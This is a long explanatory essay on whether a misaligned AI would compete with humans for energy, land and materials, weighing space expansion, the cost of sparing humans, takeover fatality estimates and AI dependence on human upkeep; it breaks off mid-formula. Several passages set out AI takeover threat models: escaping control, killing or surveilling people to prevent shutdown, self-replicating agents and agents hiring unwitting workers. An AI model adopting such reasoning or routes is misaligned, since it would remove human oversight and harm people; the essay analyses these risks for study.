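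AI's total electricity use can grow even as better technology lets it do more with less. The IEA reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures applied to the same mix of work, the amount of work would have grown about fifteenfold. However, the mix is changing, and video generation and long agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

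When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Economists call this the rebound effect. It doesn't always happen, since someone with a fixed amount of work to do saves energy by buying a more efficient machine. But an AI with an open-ended goal would have good reason to use the energy it saves for more computing.

### What computing uses today

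A new AI would have to start on hardware much like today's, so current data centres are a reasonable but imperfect guide to its early needs. They also handle e-mail, banking and films, and most of the figures below include those uses.

- Electricity: shared with humans. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, which was 17% more than the year before. It projects 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Actual use is lower, because the chips don't all run flat out at once.
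- Cooling: only partly shared. People don't need chilled server halls, but the chilling uses electricity and water that they do need. The research firm Gartner expects cooling to take 195 of the 565 TWh that it forecasts for data centres in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.
- Water: shared. Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* reports estimates by the energy consultancy Rystad of 222 billion litres for direct cooling in 2025 and up to 644 billion in 2030, or 388 billion with aggressive saving. United Nations University researchers project 9.3 trillion litres for 2030, as UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) reports, because they also count the water that goes into generating the electricity.
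- Land: shared. The same UN researchers put the footprint at 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 and more than 14,500 in 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2026). This includes land for power generation and supply chains. Even the 2030 figure is only about 0.01% of the world's land.
- Metals: shared. Van de Graaf (2025), in an article for the International Monetary Fund, cites a projection of more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year by 2030, about 2% of world demand.

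A digital AI doesn't need food, breathable air or fertile soil, so the argument that it has different needs from humans is correct about these. But this reduces competition less than it seems to, because a field covered with solar panels to power the AI would still grow less wheat.

Under Gause's law, competition arises only when a shared resource is scarce, and computing still uses too little electricity to make it scarce worldwide. Data centres accounted for 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh increase in world electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Most of the rest came from uses such as factories, air conditioners and electric cars.

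Data centres have a larger effect on electricity demand in some places. They accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that data centres used 23% of the country's metered electricity that year, up from 5% in 2015, while homes used 28%. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for its computers, compared with the roughly 800 MW that San Diego draws on average.

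PJM, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has had trouble securing enough capacity to meet growing demand. It holds auctions in which power companies commit to having capacity available in a future year. In December 2025, PJM (2025) announced that its forecast of peak demand for 2027/28 was about 5,250 MW above the forecast for the year before, with data centres responsible for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase. The capacity it secured for 2027/28 fell 6,623 MW short of its reliability requirement. PJM still had a reserve margin of 14.8%, against a target of 20%, and expected the gap to narrow, so the shortfall doesn't mean there will be blackouts.

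People do pay for the shortage, though. The auction price of capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $333.44 for 2027/28, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Utility Dive (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 9% of the wholesale price of power in the first seven months of 2026 to existing and expected data centres.

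Rising prices work a little like falling nitrogen in the plankton example. A data centre that earns a lot from each unit of electricity can keep buying at a price that makes a poor household turn down its heating, even if nobody intends that result. Unlike plankton, people can respond to scarcity by producing more of the resource. The IEA argues that data centres needn't raise prices under the right policies, and that steady demand can even lower them by making fuller use of power stations and grids.

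Humans are on both sides of this competition, because companies build data centres to produce services that people pay for. The major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. These figures show that AI can compete with households for electricity even though it doesn't need food, but they don't suggest that AI systems are acquiring power stations for their own purposes.

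### How much growth the Earth could take

Data centres use a very small share of the energy, land and materials the planet could supply, so an AI might be able to grow for a very long time before it competed with humans for them. How long depends on how fast it grows.

Data centres use 485 TWh a year, an average of about 55 GW. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,360 watts per square metre, which comes to about 170,000 terawatts (TW) over the area of the Earth's disc. That is about 3.1 million times as much as data centres use.

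A factor of 3.1 million sounds inexhaustible, but it is only about 22 doublings. At one doubling a year, data centres would use as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 22 years. At the 17% growth of 2025, the number of years n follows from

1.17ⁿ = 3.1 million, so n = ln(3.1 million) / ln(1.17) ≈ 95

The IEA's projection for 2030 implies slower growth, of about 14% a year, which would extend this to about 111 years. With 17% growth, starting from the UN researchers' estimate of 448 TWh for consumption in 2025, instead of 485 TWh, delays the result by only six months.

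Humans would be in trouble long before then, and land is one reason. Bardi puts the average solar power available at the best sites on the ground at about 200 watts per square metre. If panels everywhere turned a fifth of that into electricity, which is a generous assumption given cloud and high latitudes, each square kilometre would yield 40 MW. Covering all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW, and covering a tenth of it, roughly the area that farmers now use for crops, would produce 600 TW.

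Heat is the other limit. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground don't add much to the planet's total, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Nuclear power does add heat, as would solar power beamed down from orbit. A rough estimate of the warming needs some assumptions:

- All the electricity comes from sources that add heat, and we count only the heat from the electricity itself. Reactors would also release heat at the power station, and burning fuel would add greenhouse gases.
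- The Earth absorbs 70% of incoming sunlight, or about 120,000 TW, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C).
- It loses heat by radiation, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. For small changes, 1% more heat therefore raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%.
- Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air, multiply the warming by 2.5.

If P is the added heat in terawatts, the eventual warming in degrees Celsius is then about

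2.5 × (288 / 4) × (P / 120,000) = P / 670

Heat from today's data centres warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. Warming it by a full degree would take about 670 TW, some 12,000 times the power they use now.

| Point reached | Average power | Doublings from 2025 | Years at 17% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cover a tenth of all land | 600 TW | 13 | 59 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1°C | 670 TW | 14 | 60 |
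| Solar panels cover all land | 6,000 TW | 17 | 74 |
| Power use equals all incoming sunlight | 170,000 TW | 22 | 95 |

The land and heat rows are alternatives because they assume different sources of power. Ground-based solar panels couldn't reach the level in the last row, and reaching it with other sources would be catastrophic, because the extra heat would raise the average surface temperature to about 86°C even without climate feedbacks.

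At 17% growth a year, solar panels would go from covering a tenth of the land to covering all of it in only 15 years. Someone in year 50 could see the deserts filling up with panels and most farmland still untouched, and yet have very little time left.

The table shows what would happen if 17% growth continued, but that growth may not last even ten years. The IEA says shortages of gas turbines, transformers and memory chips are already slowing construction, and it expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Growth today depends on human demand, so it would slow if customers stopped paying for more computing. The growth in the table would lead to disaster only if an AI sought more computing without limit and humans couldn't stop it from building.

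People who argue that digital AIs and humans have different needs also have to assume that the AIs' growth would stop or go elsewhere while humans still had enough to live on. There is room elsewhere, since the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. But an AI built on Earth would start with the power stations, mines and land already here.

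## Would it go to space, or spare humans because that is cheap?

According to the space argument, a powerful AI would expand away from Earth, because a machine can work almost anywhere and most of the energy and matter within reach lies elsewhere. The growth described in the previous section would then happen where nobody lives. According to a second argument, which applies even if the AI stays, Earth is so small compared with everything a superintelligence could own that the AI would lose almost nothing by letting us keep it, and so would have little reason to take it.

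Both arguments get the sizes right. What they have to explain is how a fact about sizes tells us what an AI would choose.

### Going to space isn't the same as leaving Earth

Space would be easier for machines than for humans. Machines need no air, food or gravity, they can shut down during a long journey, and nobody has to bring them back. NASA's Voyager 1 probe has reached interstellar space, while no human has travelled much beyond the Moon.

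Space has drawbacks for computers too. On Earth, air and water carry heat away from chips, but in a vacuum it can only radiate away. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, reports that cooling one megawatt of computing takes about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) of panel. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about 1.2 square kilometres. Still, a superintelligence would presumably handle cooling better than our engineers do.

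An AI able to use space would not necessarily leave Earth alone, so the argument is missing a step. As millions of Europeans emigrated to the Americas in the nineteenth century, Europe built more factories. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI can take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things. An AI with an open-ended goal will use Earth whenever it gains more from doing so than it loses, however much richer the asteroids are.

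The claim would also have to hold for every AI that anyone builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Similarly, if an AI flew off to the asteroid belt, its makers would still want a product they could sell, and the next model they built might stay on Earth.

### Everything starts on Earth

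An AI that ended up living off Earth would have to get there in roughly this order:

1. It escapes human control while running in data centres on the ground.
2. It obtains rockets, launch sites, satellites and chips, all from factories on Earth.
3. It builds mines, refineries and chip factories in space that can make all their own parts.

The AI's growth stops depending on Earth's resources only after the third step. By then, it will already have needed much of our industry and clashed with humans over whether they can switch it off. It may also own many factories on Earth, which it would be odd to abandon.

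In 2026, people have only just begun the second step. Google launched a prototype satellite on 1 October, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. It carries four AI chips and solar arrays of about one kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* It would take some 55 million such satellites to match the average power of today's data centres. Google thinks computing in space could become feasible around 2035, but only if the price of a launch falls to about $200 per kilogram, from $1,500 to $2,900 now.

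SpaceX has far bigger plans. On 25 November, the US Federal Communications Commission allowed it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, over objections from competitors and astronomers about collisions and debris (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). Each could generate up to 250 kW, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, and SpaceX loses the licence if it isn't operating the first one by November 2033. The complete fleet would have a peak output of 250 GW, about four and a half times what data centres use on average today. SpaceX's record is 165 launches in a year, but Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reports that it expects to launch the first satellite in 2027 and is aiming for 30 launches a day by 2030.

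Even if all of this works, every satellite will be built from metal mined and chips made on Earth. A move into space would therefore increase demand for Earth's materials for a long time.

Companies want to put data centres in orbit partly because people can block them on the ground. Voters in ten US states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026. The satellite executives whom Saxena quotes present orbit as a way round local opposition and scarce power, though they admit that computing there still costs far more than on the ground. An AI that had escaped human control could ignore planning laws, so the ground would be more attractive to it than it is to SpaceX.

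### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Suppose the AI does expand through the solar system and eventually surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures all its light. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach it. Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight the AI would give up by doing so.

At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

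πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth's radius, R, is about 6,370 km and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 million km, so Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun gives off as much light in about a seventieth of a second as Earth catches in a year.

Yudkowsky argues that this number gives us no reason to expect the AI to let us have the light. He compares our position to that of someone asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but you shouldn't expect him to give it to you. He would spend $77 on a biscuit because he wanted it, not because he could afford it. Random generosity wouldn't help much either, since he would run out of money after about two billion gifts of that size, and there are many more possible gifts than that.

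The AI will spare humans if doing so takes a smaller share of its resources than the most it would give up for our survival. The solar system is so large that sparing us takes only a tiny share, but an AI that would give up nothing for our survival will still take our sunlight.

The comparison with Arnault isn't quite fair, because he does give to charity and humans would be asking only to keep something they already have, not for a gift. A closer case might be a man whose small firm Arnault has bought, who asks to keep a pension of $77 a year so that he doesn't starve. Most people would pay it because they care a little about a man they have ruined, so this version assumes that v is above zero.

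c can also be larger than the sunlight calculation suggests. Long before an AI could build a shell around the Sun, sparing us would mainly delay it, because it would have to build more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. That holds for a patient AI, but if the AI discounted the future at 10% a year, as a commercial investor might, a one-month delay would lose it about 0.8% of the total value, some 17 million times as much as it would lose in sunlight.

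Competition between AIs could also give an AI more to lose by sparing humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares's post, thinks a conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A delay of a few days could decide which of two rivals gets most of the resources, even though it would hardly matter to a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it.

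There are also ways to keep people alive that use fewer resources than leaving the Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 GW, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing the food would take much more, but still only a small fraction of that sunlight. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for humans might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might even scan people's brains and run them as programs, which would take even fewer resources.

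### Would it trade with us?

An AI with no concern for humans might still leave us our land and sunlight if it got something in return. Economists have a famous result, Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries and the hours of work each needs:

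| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 for the hot dogs and 20 for the buns). Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

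This works because the countries give up different amounts of one food to make the other. In the time it takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Trading at any rate between those two figures, such as the two buns per hot dog here, leaves both better off.

However, the law compares trading with not trading. It assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and its people whatever happens, so it can't tell us whether Freedonia would do better by invading. Let T be Freedonia's gain from trade, L what Sylvania's land would be worth to it, and C the cost of seizing the land. A ruthless Freedonia invades if

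L − C > T

Here T is one hour. If the land would save Freedonia three hours and seizing it would take one, Freedonia does better by invading. For humans to be safe on these grounds alone, we would have to turn our $77 of sunlight into goods that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks that would be rather odd, and he seems to be right.

Even without an invasion, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. Horses could still pull things after people bought cars, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their numbers collapsed. If a machine can do a translator's daily work for a cent, nobody will pay the translator more than a cent for it.

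The best reply to this pessimism is *We Don't Trade With Ants* (Grace, 2023), which disputes the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Grace argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. She estimates that for $5 they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clear of crumbs, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

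We don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return, and they may not have the memory to keep a bargain. If we could tell them that we would put a plate of honey in the garden if they left the kitchen, both sides would gain. An AI can talk to us, so the communication barrier that keeps us from trading with ants wouldn't keep it from trading with us.

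Grace is right about the ants, and her argument is most useful for the period when AI is already powerful but still can't do everything we can. It applies less later, as she partly concedes, because ants will always fit into places where we don't, whereas an AI may eventually have no gaps for us to fill. The main thing we could offer then would be to get out of its way, and the AI would have reason to trade for that only if removing us by force would take a lot of resources (a large C in the inequality). Such a trade also looks a lot like surrender, since humans would be handing over land in exchange for their lives.

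### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

Some optimists argue from biology instead of economics. They say that species with conflicting interests mostly don't exterminate one another. Some cooperate, as we do with the bees that pollinate our crops. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, and most ignore each other. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to wipe us out, but also to work with us or avoid us, so these optimists see no reason to expect extermination to become more common than it has been in nature.

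This usefully challenges the idea that superior power must end in slaughter. But it counts every pair of species equally, and most pairs, like humans and deep-sea plankton, hardly meet. Humans and a new AI would share power grids, mines and computer networks from the first day. The optimists also admit that indifference can be deadly, as the orangutans' case shows. And if more ability makes both attack and avoidance easier, that doesn't tell us that the AI would choose each as often as animals do.

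Jellyfish also differ from us in that they can't switch anyone off.

### The case from slight concern

None of these routes makes v unnecessary. Christiano thinks v could be above zero, and accuses Soares of leaving out the most important question.

Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Even a faint preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is around $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI might well care that much about the civilisation that created it. If it were willing to give up a billionth of what it has, that would be twice what the sunlight calculation requires. Christiano adds that preferences seem to form in messy ways, and that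 he knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

Soares replies that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as solving all of alignment. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping actual humans. Similarly, dog breeders are fond of dogs but have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. A mind with many small preferences could also have some cruel ones, and nothing ensures that the kind ones are the strongest.

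Christiano has the stronger argument on one point. To be nearly certain of extinction, someone must be nearly certain that v is below about a billionth, and nobody knows enough about how training shapes an AI's minor preferences to be that confident. For the same reason, it would be reckless to rely on v being high enough. Christiano himself put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%.

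This disagreement doesn't depend on whether the AI runs on silicon. If an AI ends up caring about us a little, that will probably be because of human writing or its developers' partly successful efforts to make it care, and an AI running on nerve cells could learn from both.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die, averaged over the possible outcomes, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

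| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including extinction |
| AI that actively wants to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if growth hasn't caused extinction | 5% | about 25% of people, on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

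The first row depends heavily on the argument from slight concern. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI is at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. This includes cases where the motive comes from others, such as aliens it might later meet who might reward it for our survival. He then allows a 20% chance that slight motivation isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against others, or never gets round to such a minor task. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or roughly 70%, and a few smaller adjustments give the figures in the table.

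A reader who replied to Greenblatt shared many of his intuitions but put the chance of even slight concern at 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5% in the same multiplication gives 10%, and most people probably die. So two people who agree on the structure of the problem can reach opposite forecasts because they differ on one guess about AI psychology. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He has also lowered his estimate of the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people from 50% to 20%. I'd treat his figures as only one well-informed person's guess, but they show that extinction isn't certain even after an AI takeover.

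### Humans as a threat

So far we have considered only the sunlight, land and time an AI would give up by sparing humans. But the people it spared might also switch it off or build another AI.

Let r be the extra probability that the AI loses power because it left humans alone. If losing power would mean losing nearly everything, the expected loss from sparing us is about r, in the same units as c. If r is one in a million, that is more than 2,000 times the loss from leaving us the sunlight. For Arnault, the equivalent request would rise from $77 to $170,000.

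Soares is particularly concerned that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. Humans on their own might stand no chance against the first AI, but the second might be a serious opponent. Moving to the asteroid belt wouldn't protect the first AI, because the second could follow. Running on nerve cells instead of chips wouldn't protect it either.

But attacking is risky too, because it might fail and would alert everyone who hadn't yet noticed the danger. It could also wreck the power stations and factories that the AI needs, and kill the people who keep them running. Whether attacking is riskier than leaving humans alone depends on how strong the AI is. A weak AI would be foolish to start a war, and an overwhelmingly strong one would hardly need to. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans harmless using much less than a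 trillionth of its resources. The most dangerous time is probably in between, when an AI could win a war but couldn't yet be safe without one. Greenblatt likewise expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to secure their position otherwise.

Another reader of Soares's post suggested keeping humans harmless by assigning several superintelligent police officers to each person, and argued that the officers needn't use much energy compared with the person's own body. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than watching them well enough to catch every attempt to build a competitor. Both could be right, since surveillance may take very few resources and killing even fewer. In that case, an AI with no concern for us would kill us, while one with a little concern could spare the resources to watch us.

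### Alive but not in charge

An AI that watches everyone closely enough to stop them from switching it off has already taken control of their future. If its goals conflict with ours, it can't be safe from us without taking away our power. So even if slight concern for humans would lead an AI to spare them, that would mostly mean that humans lose power instead of going extinct.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats human survival with a tiny, permanent share of resources as a likely outcome if AI development continues on its current path. Life might still be very comfortable. Farm animals suffer because they are useful to us, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them. If it wanted us around at all, it could give us excellent lives using a tiny amount of matter. The post compares this to how humans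 might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that took almost no resources to protect. But humanity's descendants would get only a sliver of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach, and would have no way to get more.

If an AI is patient and we pose little threat, keeping us alive would take about a billionth of its resources, while giving us a real share of power would presumably take at least 1%. An AI that valued us at anything between those two, which differ by a factor of ten million, would keep us alive without giving us any say. This outcome therefore seems less fragile than one commenter claimed. The commenter argued that an AI that valued us slightly less would let us die out, and one that valued us slightly more would share power. The outcome is more fragile early on, when an AI is in a hurry or still afraid of us and keeping us alive takes more of its resources.

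The illustrative figures in the first section, a 50% chance of conflicting goals and a 40% chance that the AI wins, multiply to a 20% chance of takeover. If Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the risk of extinction is 5%. The risk of disempowerment stays close to 20%, because a takeover in his sense already means that AIs hold effectively all the power. Proof that sparing humans would take even fewer resources than Yudkowsky calculated might lower the risk of extinction, but it would barely change the risk of disempowerment.

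## Does the AI's need for human upkeep protect us?

The arguments about space and about how little an AI would lose by sparing us both concern an AI that could manage without us, which today's AI can't. If everyone died tonight, the power stations and data centres would stop. An AI that understood this would have a selfish reason to keep people alive, even if it cared nothing for them.

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. We look after our animals because we depend on them, and he thought it reasonable to suppose that machines would "treat us kindly" for the same reason, since they would need us to fuel them, repair them and build new ones.

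The comparison is less comforting than he suggested. A farmer who depends on his cattle maintains the herd, but he'll slaughter any one cow when that is profitable, and the cattle have no say in how the farm is run. Similarly, an AI that relied on human workers would have no reason to keep more people than the work required.

Butler also saw that the protection might not last, though he was inconsistent about it. He first writes that the birth of new machines will always remain in our hands. A few lines later, he grants that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, because people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He ends by urging his readers to destroy every machine immediately, so the prospect of kind treatment can't have reassured him much.

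### What people do for AI hardware

Butler's list of services has aged well. People still do all of the following for the machines that AI runs on:

- Power: workers run power stations, repair lines and transformers, and build new ones as demand grows.
- Cooling: technicians look after the pumps, fans and chillers that stop the chips from overheating.
- Repair: someone has to replace dead chips and broken cables, which can mean climbing a pole or squeezing through a crawl space.
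- Chip making: factories turn very pure quartz into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines, which specialists keep correctly adjusted.
- Mining: the quartz, copper and other raw materials come from mines all over the world, and each mine needs people on the spot.

*Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes what it would take for AIs to manage without these people. Cotra works at METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. She counts a population of AIs as self-sufficient if they, with their robots and factories, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

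To manage without human upkeep, AIs would need much more than electricity. Robots would have to repair the existing hardware and eventually replace it. For a while, the AIs could run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but after that they would need new mines, chip factories, buildings and power stations. In the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

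Self-sufficiency also depends on which machines people have already installed. An AI might be capable of running a power station through robots, but if humans were still doing that work when they died, there might be no robots in the building and no time to make any. Cotra thinks companies will race to automate their own production, so regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay automation by no more than a couple of years once AI is good enough.

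### How close the robots are

Cotra debated the timing with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics and self-driving cars, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They start from much the same picture of robotics in 2026. Manufacturers are producing humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful yet.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding robots back. Cotra suspects it is the AI that controls them, in which case automation could come sooner, since AI is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are the bigger problem. A robot can dance, he says, because dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, which humans judge with the help of the many touch sensors in their hands. Human bodies also last for decades and heal from minor injuries, so a robot whose elbow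 motor wears out after a week would be a poor replacement.

Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time. In most factories, it's cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and have a person bring it parts than to buy a robot that can walk. This arrangement could automate 95 to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a human. The last few per cent matter because a factory that needs one person to clear jams will stop at the first jam if that person is dead.

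Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few thousand people in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that chips are scarce and valuable, so companies will pay to train AI on that knowledge. She also expects AI to become much better at working things out by trial and error.

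In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. Both forecasts are individual judgements made without a detailed model.

Some arithmetic shows what ten years would require. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double production every year. The total after n years is

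10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The number of robots would pass a million in the seventh year, ten million in the tenth and a hundred million in the fourteenth. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of humans to sustain today's AI, and Lee doesn't dispute it, but nobody seems to have counted. If one robot could replace one worker, ten years of doubling would produce only just enough robots to reach the bottom of that range. The robots would also have to be durable. If they lasted only a week, the number in working order would be about 1% of all those built, and each of these milestones would come more than six years later.

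The doubling is only an assumption, and production could grow faster. AI might also need far fewer bodies once specialised machines did most of the work. Cotra also allows for a stranger possibility, that very capable AIs could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that would take decades, but neither has much evidence. On the robot route alone, Cotra's estimate of ten years looks optimistic, while Lee's estimate of fifty leaves very little room for AI to speed up the engineering.

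AI's dependence on humans will probably end gradually. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures this dependence by how much output would fall if the humans disappeared. In farming, it would fall by 100%, since tractors can't plough without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can only just keep going without humans, and "parity" for the point at which losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the humans. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy. She expects chip and power production to reach it later, because AI first needs physical skills and enough robots to use them.

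Adequacy, the point at which AI could keep itself running without people, is the point to worry about for our safety. Until then, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. An AI that had reached adequacy might lose 95% of its output by killing everyone, but it could rebuild, and a patient AI might accept the loss.

### An AI that pays its own bills

People could easily confuse self-sufficiency with another kind of independence, which is financial. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI agents that earn money online and spend it on the computing they run on. They set out four levels:

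1. A human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by cutting off its accounts.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its own costs, but its host can still shut it down.
3. The agent also copies itself to new servers faster than people take the copies down.
4. It also rewrites its own strategy and code when conditions change.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. One company reports that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run in some set-ups, or about $168 for a full week. Qu and colleagues mention a developer whose agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The two sums are similar, though they come from different systems and one week of blogging isn't a steady income. However, in a 2025 benchmark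 of complete freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of them, though newer agents probably do better.

Even an agent at the fourth level, which pays its own bills, runs on servers that people built and electricity that people supply. If those people died, its money would buy nothing. For the purposes of Butler's argument, it depends on us just as much as a chatbot whose owner pays the bills.

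Money could still weaken the protection that dependence gives us, because an AI agent with money can hire workers. Qu and colleagues point out that at least one website already lets AI agents pay people to do physical tasks. A technician paid to replace a fan needn't know that the client is an AI or what it is planning. The need for human labour protects us only if the workers know who they are working for and enough of them refuse.

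### Could dependence make AI helpful?

Butler took it for granted that machines that needed us would treat us well. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model to work out when this would be true. It is a model of natural selection. The AIs in it don't plan or even know that they depend on anyone, but behaviour that leaves more copies becomes more common. The model works like this:

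1. A lineage is a set of AI copies with the same inherited behaviour, such as a family of models from one developer. The copies share software and infrastructure, so they can all fail together.
2. In each round of training and release, a copy either puts everything it earns into making more copies or spends a fraction c of it on something that benefits humans. Lo and Zhao call the second kind of behaviour aligned. Let f be the share of copies that behave this way.
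3. In each round there is a probability p of a shock that hits the whole lineage, such as a faulty update, a power failure or people switching the hardware off on purpose. After a shock, a copy leaves descendants only if something restores it.
4. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. If s = 1, their targeting is perfect. If s = 0.5, they take no notice of how a copy has behaved. The difference between the two probabilities is r = 2s − 1.
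5. The lineage may also be able to repair itself. hH is the number of copies that human repair brings back for each copy it reaches, and hA is the number that self-repair brings back.

Growth multiplies from round to round, so a single disaster can undo any amount of success. A lineage that doubles 20 times and then falls to zero has no descendants. The lineages that win in the long run are therefore those with the highest average *logarithm* of growth, which is

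p × log[hA + (1 − s)hH + f r hH] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − f c)]

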